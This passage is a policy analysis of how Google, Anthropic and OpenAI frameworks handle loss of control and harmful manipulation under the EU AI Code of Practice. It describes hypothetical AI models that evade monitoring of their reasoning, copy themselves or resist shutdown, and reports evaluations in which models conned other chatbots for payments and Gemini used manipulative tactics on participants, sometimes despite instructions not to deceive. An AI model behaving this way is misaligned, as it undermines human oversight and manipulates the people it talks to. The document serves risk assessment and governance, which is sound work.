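The merger also lets Google describe its levels as a single scale, on which risks from misalignment may begin at the TCL and become severe at the two research levels. This helps Google meet the Code's requirement for a tier that the model has not reached, because a model that reached the TCL would still have two levels above it.

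The weakness of Google's scale is that its lowest level measures stealth and awareness, while the upper two measure research. A model could become much better at evading oversight without getting any better at machine learning, and Google has no higher level for such a model. The same improvements in reasoning may raise both abilities, but Google's framework doesn't establish that they will.

### Replication and resistance to shutdown

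Anthropic and OpenAI had both downgraded self-replication before the Code listed it as a source of risk. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint" for autonomous capabilities, which triggered further tests and faster preparation but did not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic said the original threshold was provisional and that abilities at that level did not justify its ASL-3 protections. The current RSP has no separate threshold for replication.

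OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its first framework had tracked "Model Autonomy" as one category. Version 2 kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved Autonomous Replication and Adaptation to the Research Categories, because OpenAI did not think the threat model for the latter was mature enough.

The new category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. It applies whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative, but excludes cases that rely on capabilities OpenAI already tracks. A model that spread by breaking into other computers would therefore fall under cybersecurity. If a model did fit the new category, OpenAI plans to make the category a Tracked Category, so it would still have to write the thresholds after finding the danger.

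Google has no separate level for replication either. A model that resisted shutdown could reach the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, since it would be undermining human control. Google also notes that its security for model weights helps prevent a model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

The case for dropping these thresholds is that replication is dangerous mainly when combined with something else. A weak model that copied itself would be a nuisance that its developers could probably deal with. But the Code defines loss of control partly in terms of the ability to shut a model down, and shutting it down would be much harder if copies were running on other people's computers. A signatory therefore has to consider replication in its assessment even if it has no threshold for it.

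### OpenAI's three tiers

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has published a scale for a risk it calls loss of control. Its Frontier Governance Framework begins with the same outcome as the Code and adds two examples: a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Both examples come from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

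OpenAI's clause about crimes covers some cases that the Code's definition might not. If an AI agent stole money from a customer's account and staff switched it off a minute later, they would have kept the ability to shut it down. The Code's definition could still apply because they failed to direct the agent reliably, but OpenAI's wording covers the case much more clearly.

The tiers combine how well a model works on its own with how well it can deceive people or avoid detection, and they do not mention crimes.

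| Tier | Ability to work | Ability to deceive or avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but not at the level of an expert | Shows basic awareness of its situation and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection under various kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
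| 3 | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion of human control or rule it out |

A model that worked as well as an expert but was poor at deception would not fully fit OpenAI's Tier 1 or Tier 2. Google's TCL requires only the ability to get around basic oversight, so it would probably apply to a deceptive model earlier than Tier 2 would.

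OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement". The exception is puzzling because none of the three descriptions mentions self-improvement or the speed of AI research. OpenAI carried its other thresholds over to the new document but not those for self-improvement, so readers have to consult the Preparedness Framework for the one part of the scale that OpenAI considers settled.

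OpenAI's explanation of what might cause loss of control is also narrower than the Code's. It lists self-improvement twice, along with misalignment and deception, but omits self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification. One of OpenAI's Tier 3 examples is a model that can acquire resources despite active attempts to stop it, which partly covers these omissions.

The top tier would also be difficult to confirm, because a model that could hide its behaviour from every monitor might look like a lower-tier model in tests. With a cyber threshold, testers can eventually watch a model break into a system, but with loss of control the strongest evidence might be that testers no longer trust their own tests. OpenAI treats a model as past a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it, and this practice is therefore more important for loss of control than for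 the other risks.

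## OpenAI's removal of persuasion in April 2025

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the Code's four risks that OpenAI once tracked and then dropped entirely. From December 2023, OpenAI tested its leading models for persuasion before release and had rules for what to do if one became too persuasive. It ended both in April 2025, three months before the final Code required signatories to assess manipulation.

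### Persuasion in the first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through fixed content or conversation. The category also included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access).

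OpenAI's main concern was that models could produce persuasive content in large amounts at little cost. Strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast. Once a model can persuade at a given level, it can produce any amount of content at that level for almost no money. OpenAI therefore defined each risk level by the kind of human persuasion a model could match at that low cost.

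| Level | What the model's content could match | OpenAI's reason for the level | What the level triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact | OpenAI could release the model |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source | Similar to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | OpenAI could release the model |
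| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | No release until safeguards lowered the risk to Medium; stronger security against theft |
| Critical | Persuasion strong enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No further development until safeguards lowered the risk to High |

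OpenAI did not explain what a "country-wide change agent" was, but it presumably meant someone like the leader of a national political movement. It called its estimates of the upper three levels speculative and expected to refine them.

The framework included a worked example of a model with High persuasion risk. In that example, OpenAI would delay the release until safeguards had reduced the risk, and would tighten security because foreign disinformation groups might try to steal the model.

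OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the danger of AI persuasion seriously at the time. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes his prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence.

The framework also sketched possible tests. One would measure whether long-term conversations with a digital "friend" changed people's political beliefs more when the friend was a model than when it was a human. Others would check whether a model could persuade OpenAI employees to enter their login details on a fake website or copy the model's weights to a new location.

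### What the tests found

OpenAI ran its most realistic published persuasion tests on GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI content was no more persuasive than the human content overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases. That was just enough to cross the Medium threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

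OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in every other category. A model's overall rating was the highest of its category ratings, so the persuasion rating alone made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice separately, on more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the measured effect was close to zero for both AI conversations (0.8%) and AI clips (−0.72%). OpenAI rated the voice version's persuasion risk Low.

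From late 2024, OpenAI relied mainly on tests that were easier to repeat. The *o1 system card* (2024) describes one based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human graders scored the replies from 1 to 5 in 3,000 evaluations.

OpenAI turned the scores into a percentile, the probability that graders would rate a random AI reply above a random human one. Its models scored between 80% and 90%, and OpenAI set the threshold for clearly superhuman performance at 95%. The graders were not the people who held the opinions, so the test measured how persuasive an argument looked to a third party rather than whether it changed anyone's mind.

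In two other tests, models tried to manipulate GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the tested model played a con artist trying to get a payment from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. OpenAI ran the conversation 1,000 times. In MakeMeSay, the tested model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o working out what the word was.

| Model | ChangeMyView percentile | MakeMePay: conversations ending in a payment | MakeMeSay: games won | OpenAI's rating |
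|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 80th to 90th | 27% | About 20% uplift over GPT-4o | Medium |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 80th to 90th | 79% before safety measures | 73% before safety measures | Medium |
| Deep research (February 2025) | 80th to 90th | 36% | 24% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Not reported | 57% | 72% | Medium |

The results varied widely and were hard to interpret, and the models' ranking depends on whether one counts payments or dollars. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the version of o3-mini without safety measures got a payment in 79% of conversations but only 9% of the available money, or about $11 per payment. Deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long research reports, got paid less than half as often but took 21% of the money, or nearly $60 per payment. GPT-4.5 often succeeded by asking for only $2 or $3.

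OpenAI also had people choose between short political messages written by different models. In December 2024, they preferred o1's messages to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time. In the o3-mini system card a month later, the figure was 53.3%, which reversed the order. OpenAI warned that GPT-4o had been updated between some of its tests, but the margins were too small to rank the models reliably in any case.

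Every model in the table received the same rating, partly because the scale was coarse. Medium meant that a model was as persuasive as typical human content, while High meant that it was as persuasive as someone who could sway a country. A model could beat nearly nine in ten persuasive forum replies and still be far from High, and even a score above 95% would not have shown that it could swing an election.

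By February 2025, OpenAI was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. Its *deep research system card* explains that real-world persuasion depends not only on good writing but also on how people personalise the content, how widely they distribute it, and how they present it over time. The influence operations OpenAI had caught on its platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a test of single replies cannot measure.

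OpenAI argued that deep research was in any case a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, wordy and expensive to run. The card initially suggested that OpenAI was keeping the model out of its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, partly because of the persuasion review. TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet* reports that OpenAI later called this a wording error and corrected it.

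OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, published the same week, repeated the point about real-world persuasion and included only the two games as persuasion tests. OpenAI removed the entire persuasion category seven weeks later.

### The decision of 15 April 2025

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, persuasion is neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category. OpenAI explained that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also believed that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which one company's release tests could not provide.

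OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI" (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025).

OpenAI's definition of severe harm hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, which makes it a less convincing reason for removing persuasion. The 2023 definition, under which OpenAI had listed persuasion, covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The 2025 definition kept the financial figure and changed "many" to "thousands".

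The purpose of the list changed more. In 2023 OpenAI was looking for the minimum set of "tripwires" that would have to be crossed before any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A capability could be a tripwire without being catastrophic by itself, for example if a model persuaded a guard to open a laboratory door. Under version 2, a Tracked Category needs its own plausible path to severe harm.

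OpenAI planned to handle persuasion in three main ways:

- **The Model Spec**, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views.
- **Usage rules** restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.
- **Investigations** look for misuse after release, including influence operations.

OpenAI also promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are and how users relate to them, including the effects on users' emotional well-being. At the societal level, it cited its support for state bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI content, and its role in C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for labelling the origin of digital content.

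These measures can do some good. In the December 2024 tests, the released version of o1 refused to write the political messages, so OpenAI had to leave it out of that comparison. Investigations can also reveal tactics that laboratory tests miss, as they did with emotional reliance.

But none of the measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would delay a release. Usage rules and investigations would also do little about a stolen model, which was one of the dangers in the 2023 example. Propagandists can also remove labels from content. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the labels as a signal of trust when "non-adversarial users" keep them attached.

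The removal had little immediate effect on releases, because all the models in these tests had rated Medium or lower, which the old rules already allowed OpenAI to release. Version 2 also abolished the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. In practice, the removal ended regular persuasion testing, publication of the results, and OpenAI's promise not to release models rated High for persuasion.

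Some of the persuasion category survived in the Research Categories, where Long-range Autonomy includes social engineering and Undermining Safeguards includes deception. The framework mainly no longer covers the use of a model to influence the public or to manipulate individuals for a human client.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. A Tracked Category must meet all five, so one clear failure is enough to justify removing persuasion.

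Persuasion probably passes the plausibility test, which requires only an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm. For example, a hostile group could use a model to talk privately with millions of people during an epidemic and persuade enough of them to refuse treatment that thousands die. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives one reason to think AI would help such a group: a chatbot can adjust its strategy to each reply, which allows more targeted manipulation than a fixed message.

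GPT-4o was no more persuasive than professional writers overall, and its spoken arguments had almost no effect after a week. This is good evidence about GPT-4o, but it doesn't settle whether persuasion meets the criterion, which concerns what frontier AI could enable. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, for example, largely because of what future models might do.

Persuasion most clearly fails the requirement that a risk be measurable. OpenAI needs tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, but its tests measured forum arguments and tricks played on another chatbot. Better tests would need real people, long conversations and realistic campaigns, which are slow and raise ethical problems, and OpenAI could hardly test a model by trying to swing a national election. Even in the GPT-4o voice study, OpenAI avoided states with close races and afterwards played participants clips supporting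 the other side, to limit any lasting influence.

This failure is a reason to put persuasion in a Research Category rather than remove it. OpenAI created that group partly for capabilities that need more work "before they can be rigorously measured". In the same revision that removed persuasion, it moved nuclear and radiological risks, which are also hard to study, into the group.

The severity of the harm depends on how persuasive the model is. Under OpenAI's definition, a stolen election would not count as severe harm unless it led to mass casualties or an economic crisis, and most scams and propaganda campaigns would also fall short. But a model at the old Critical level, the highest, could help someone control a nation-state, which could lead to thousands of deaths. OpenAI's case is therefore reasonable for the persuasion it had observed but weak for the Critical level.

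The requirement that the harm be "net new" favours keeping persuasion, although propaganda and fraud are ancient and OpenAI could argue that states were already running large influence campaigns in 2021. An outcome also counts as new if people could not previously achieve it at that scale or cost, or if that kind of attacker could not. A small group that could hold a separate, skilful conversation with every voter in a country would meet that description. OpenAI had based its 2023 persuasion category on this fall in cost.

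The last criterion, that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, is the most disputed. OpenAI could argue that opinions usually change slowly, so journalists, opponents and governments have time to respond. GPT-4o's voice had almost no effect on opinions after a week, which fits this view, though one study of a weakly persuasive model is limited evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers this criterion the only technical explanation for the exclusion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepts its basic purpose, since a company can reasonably give less priority to harms that society can fix after they begin. He objects that people who have been persuaded may not want to fix anything. If a model convinces a government's supporters that the government needs its new emergency powers, they will resist attempts to remove those powers. A highly persuasive model might also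 convince people that it is not dangerous.

This is a strong argument against treating all persuasion as reversible. It applies best to very capable models, because many people who fall for an ordinary scam later want their money back. The criterion is also ambiguous. OpenAI applies it to the outcome "once realized", so a campaign that took months could still qualify if it ended in a massacre.

On balance, OpenAI had good reasons to stop treating persuasion as a category with mature tests, but those reasons do not explain why it did not make persuasion a Research Category. A capability needs only the potential to "cause or contribute to" severe harm to qualify. OpenAI could say that it was continuing the research elsewhere, but its promises for Research Categories, which include periodic reviews and, where feasible, public summaries of the findings, did not cover persuasion.

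### The critics and their opponents

Mowshowitz had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the original framework, and one that other companies' frameworks lacked. The main complaint about its removal is that a company should track a danger before it becomes serious, because afterwards there may be too little time to prepare. Mowshowitz accepts that other teams at OpenAI and society can deal with Medium-level risks, but doubts that society could cope with a model at the Critical level.

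OpenAI can reply that it reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns something important, so it can bring persuasion back. But it would first have to notice that the risk had grown, and without regular tests, the first sign might be a successful persuasion campaign. The old tests were not a reliable warning either, since none of them could show that a model had reached High. Mowshowitz's argument therefore supports developing better tests more than restoring the old ones.

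*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article by Goldman and Kahn (2025), reports the views of other critics. The mildest response came from Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe. Krishna thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics. This is close to OpenAI's own explanation, and it raises the question of what happens where regulators have no rules.

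Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutions, objected that the decision ignored context. She said persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who understand little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties is poorly suited to such cases, where the harm may affect people individually. OpenAI could answer that it never meant the framework to cover every serious harm, and that its work on emotional well-being addresses some of these cases. It is fair to ask whether that work is good enough, but a catastrophic-risk framework may be the wrong place to settle the question.

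Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and asked whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were increasingly giving a risk lower priority just as their models came closer to posing it.

The published ratings only weakly support Bogen's worry. OpenAI rated persuasion Medium from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and never reported a model close to High. But persuasion was among the first categories to rise above Low, and the Medium band was so wide that a model could improve a great deal without leaving it. The ratings therefore don't show whether OpenAI's models were getting close to a dangerous level.

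An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, also defended the decision and thought usage rules were a reasonable way to handle disinformation. The researcher pointed out that persuasion is hard to test before release and is more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon. Persuasion can also be useful. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

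*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that criticises much of version 2, also describes removing persuasion as apparently right. It separates two concerns that OpenAI had combined. Changing people's views, which most of OpenAI's tests had measured, seems less worrying than a model's ability to manipulate and deceive. The distinction is useful because a model that deceives its overseers can defeat other safeguards. OpenAI's Research Categories still cover part of the second concern, but not people using a model to manipulate others.

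### The timing and the Code

The third draft of the Code, published in March 2025, already listed harmful manipulation. When OpenAI dropped persuasion about a month later, anyone following the drafting could see that signatories might have to assess a closely related risk.

OpenAI began its review before the March draft appeared, so that draft cannot have prompted it. OpenAI's February update for the Paris AI summit still listed persuasion as a category but announced a revised framework for later in the year. The system cards for deep research and GPT-4.5, which raised doubts about the persuasion tests, also date from February. However, there had been two earlier drafts of the Code, and OpenAI may have known what the drafters were considering.

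It is not known whether the Code influenced the final decision. OpenAI did not mention the Code in the April announcement, and the only laws it cited when explaining the persuasion change were the state bills on content origin. OpenAI may have expected regulators to deal with manipulation and seen less need to cover it voluntarily, or it may have hoped to weaken the case for including manipulation in the final Code. The dates fit either explanation, and they also fit the possibility that OpenAI paid no attention to the draft.

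Goldman and Kahn report that some Members of the European Parliament objected to the latest draft of the Code because it made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. Listing harmful manipulation as a risk would not fully answer this objection, because a model can spread false information or damage democratic debate without anyone using it for targeted manipulation.

Nor is there public evidence that OpenAI's decision affected the drafters, who kept harmful manipulation in the final text in July.

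## Harmful manipulation in the frameworks since the Code

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now name harmful manipulation in a framework. Google has published an exploratory threshold for it, while OpenAI's public text has none. Anthropic describes a system of tiers for the risks in its framework, including manipulation.

### The Code's entry

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the entry on harmful manipulation covers the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting (fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient).

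Because the entry includes decision-makers, it can cover manipulation of very few people. Months of deceptive private messages to one central banker before an interest-rate decision would qualify, as would a campaign that sends false stories to ten million voters.

The words "strategic" and "distortion" narrow the entry. A model that mistakenly gives millions of people the wrong election date changes their beliefs, but not strategically. A health ministry that uses a model to explain a vaccine accurately is persuading a large population, but hardly distorting anything. The entry defines neither word, so signatories have to decide for themselves which persuasion counts as manipulation.

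The entry particularly emphasizes multi-turn conversations and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. Neither is required, so a single post from an openly political account could still count.

The CBRN and cyber entries both refer to malicious actors, but the manipulation entry doesn't. So it could cover a company whose chatbot manipulates its customers, or a model that manipulates people without anyone asking it to. Appendix 1.3 supports this broad reading. It lists the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as a capability, and the tendency to use such abilities harmfully as a propensity.

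The harms in the Code's entry are damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), groups the Code with the AI Act as rules that define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. This is true of Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The entry has no such condition, although any systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

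The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) calls the Code's entry on harmful manipulation abstract and asks for it to name specific threats to elections, such as vote suppression. It also says the Code mentions risks to democracy only in that entry, but Appendix 1.1 includes democratic processes among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for further risks. The complaint about abstraction is fair, because two signatories could read the entry in good faith and test for quite different things.

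The table compares the entry with Google's threshold and OpenAI's definition.

| | The Code | Google: harmful manipulation level 1 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Behaviour or beliefs | Beliefs and behaviour | Behaviour, with public opinion among the examples |
| Targets | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | People in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified | No set target; the examples concern the public and democratic processes |
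| Means | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Interactions with the model | Influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, as examples |
| Harm | No set level | Severe | Severe, without a strict minimum |
| Thresholds | Signatories must set tiers | One, exploratory | None published |

### Google's exploratory threshold

Google added its Critical Capability Level for manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. In the current wording, a model reaches the level if interacting with it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings that Google has identified, and if Google can reasonably expect those changes to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

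The severity condition makes Google's level narrower than the Code's entry. Suppose a party uses a model to deceive voters and wins a regional election, but nobody is hurt and no market crashes. This is close to a typical case under the Code's entry. Google's level covers it only if Google considers a stolen regional election "severe", which the framework doesn't settle. Google also has no lower threshold (TCL) for manipulation, so its scale doesn't cover harm that is significant but not severe.

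Google's threshold refers to interactions with the model, so, read literally, it also excludes campaigns whose targets never interact with the model. For example, a propaganda office might use a model to write 100,000 social media posts. The Code's entry covers such a campaign, and Google may still stop it under its ordinary usage rules.

At this level, Google recommends Security Level 2+ for the model's weights, the same as for its CBRN and cyber levels. Version 3.1 of the framework raised all three to that standard. Google says it does not recommend a higher security level because harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk similarly leave out harms that society has time to remedy.

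Neither reason is very reassuring for elections. Voting takes place on a fixed day, so a campaign in the final week could succeed before anyone exposed it. Journalists can rebut a false story only if they see it, and they wouldn't see one spread through a million private conversations.

A better argument for modest security draws on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 models, some of them open-source, that differed in scale by a factor of more than 10,000. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, persuasive power came mainly from how many facts a model put into its replies, and less from the model's size or the personalisation of its messages. If a propagandist can get much of the effect from a smaller model that anyone can download, stealing Google's best model adds less than it would for cyber attacks. However, the study included only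 models available by May 2025, so the argument needs checking against later ones.

### Google's experiments

In March 2026 Google published the research behind its manipulation tests. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) links the research to the new threshold and describes these evaluations as the foundation for how Google tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Participants first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one.

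About a third of the participants then read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The rest discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

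Afterwards, participants recorded their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask to see a financial or health adviser, or give up part of a small bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

The study measures efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking to the model, compared with those who read the cards. Propensity is how often the model used manipulative tactics, whether or not they worked. The researchers tracked eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning other groups, false promises, and making people doubt their own perception.

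The efficacy results varied by topic:

| Topic | Hardened an existing view | Switched sides | Signed a petition or asked for advice | Gave up money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both AI versions beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards; the version told to manipulate did best | Both AI versions beat the cards | No significant difference | Both AI versions beat the cards |
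| Health | The version not told to manipulate did worse than the cards | The version told to manipulate beat the other version and the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training made it stiff and repetitive on health topics, and participants rated it as less helpful and engaging there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, so the model was compared against a stronger baseline.

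Their possible explanation for the finance result is that talking to the model helped people engage with the technical details. That would make the result harder to treat as a measure of manipulation, because some of those who moved their money may have learned something.

The propensity results come only from the public policy experiments. Gemini used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when not, even though it then had instructions not to deceive. Yet the version told to manipulate was not significantly better at changing people's views on policy.

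Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may also have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade the participant.

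A language model did the counting, which is a weakness. It was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult cases, their agreement with the AI judge scored 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Akbulut and colleagues note that the experts agreed even less with laypeople, at −0.046. That may count in the judge's favour, but it mostly suggests that people disagree about what a manipulative sentence looks like. The exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is wide enough to be informative.

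Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to sign or pay in the policy and health experiments, but their existing views hardened less often. The country tests compare how often people did these things, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards, so part of the difference could come from how readily people sign petitions or donate in general.

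Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the places where people will use it. None of the three countries they studied is in the EU, so by their reasoning the study is limited evidence about the people the Code is meant to protect. The study also covers only text, whereas Measure 3.2 of the Code calls for evaluations in every modality relevant to the risk. According to King, Google plans to study audio, video, images and agents next.

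Google's framework does not specify how large a change in beliefs is "substantial", so an outsider can't use the study's results to judge how close Gemini 3 Pro was to the threshold. Neither the threshold nor the study, which is Google's main public evidence for it, covers the use of models to produce material for influence campaigns.

### Anthropic's addition

Anthropic added manipulation to its description of its Frontier Compliance Framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but its Transparency Hub does not give the exact date or describe the tiers.

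Anthropic's testing covered manipulation by April 2026, when outside testers examined Claude Mythos Preview for all four of the Code's risks. This suggests the new heading reflects some actual work, but it does not show what result would have led Anthropic to hold the model back.

Version 3.4 of the RSP has no threshold for manipulation. The closest is its threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which applies only to models with some capacity for subterfuge. If such a model misled Anthropic's leadership about the safety of its successor, the case would also fit the Code's entry on harmful manipulation, since those leaders are high-stakes decision-makers. But the RSP would not cover a political consultant who used Claude to deceive voters.

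Anthropic also addresses this kind of misuse outside its two frameworks. The Hub lists election integrity among the other areas Anthropic studies and assesses, and Anthropic's usage policy and tests with outside experts also deal with misuse. As with OpenAI's usage rules, none of these publicly sets a level of persuasive ability at which Anthropic would stop a release.

### OpenAI's missing estimate

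OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework keeps close to the Code's definitions of CBRN and cyber risks but rewrites the one for manipulation. OpenAI's version mentions influence operations and election interference, which makes it more concrete than the Code and closer to what the European Partnership for Democracy wanted. It leaves out high-stakes decision-makers, personalised targeting, influence that people can't detect, and exploitation based on protected characteristics. OpenAI introduces its examples with "including", so it could still assess the omitted cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

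The bigger difference is that OpenAI reports that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" for manipulation. It thinks many manipulation risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, "rather than model evaluations before deployment".

This is hard to reconcile with the Code, because Measure 3.4 requires such an estimate for manipulation too, though a simple label would be enough. The early stage of OpenAI's research is a good reason to give a rough estimate, but not to leave it out.

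OpenAI's preference for monitoring has the same problem. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires monitoring after release, in addition to the evaluations required by Measure 3.2. Monitoring can also count as a safeguard, but a company has to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before it puts the model on the market, when there are no users to monitor. Data from earlier models can help with that decision, but they can't show an ability that only the new model has.

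The Code lightens some duties for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an older one. OpenAI might argue that its new models are no more manipulative than one it released before July 2025. But to qualify for the lighter duties, it would need up-to-date benchmark scores for harmful manipulation, and it ended its regular persuasion tests in April 2025.

Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers, but OpenAI's framework gives none for manipulation. Under that heading, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research". The rest of the sentence closely matches a note in Google's framework, but Google's note refers to a threshold that its framework includes. OpenAI may have drafted a tier and left it out of the public text.

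The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, so it would know whether that version contains tiers. It may, so their absence from the public summary doesn't prove a breach. The missing estimate is stronger evidence of a shortfall, because OpenAI's statement describes what the company was doing in May 2026, when the duty to make the estimate already applied, and a fuller text would not change that.

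The signatories can discuss such problems in their Signatory Taskforce. They set it up to help them apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support monitoring and the assessment of systemic risks.

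The idea suits manipulation particularly well, because influence campaigns depend on how people use a model. The discussion treated such information as a possible complement to evaluations before release, so it gives some support to OpenAI's interest in monitoring but not to replacing those evaluations with monitoring.

### Can anyone measure manipulation before release?

OpenAI's position is weaker because researchers can test a model's persuasiveness before release, by measuring whether talking to it changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which was larger than any earlier study of AI persuasion, reports three experiments in which 76,977 people talked to models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues.

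*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller experiment, run in November 2025 with 6,157 participants, that compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view on one of two political issues, and a placebo group provided the baseline. The researchers left out a human comparison because an older generation of models had already outperformed human persuaders in the researchers' first study.

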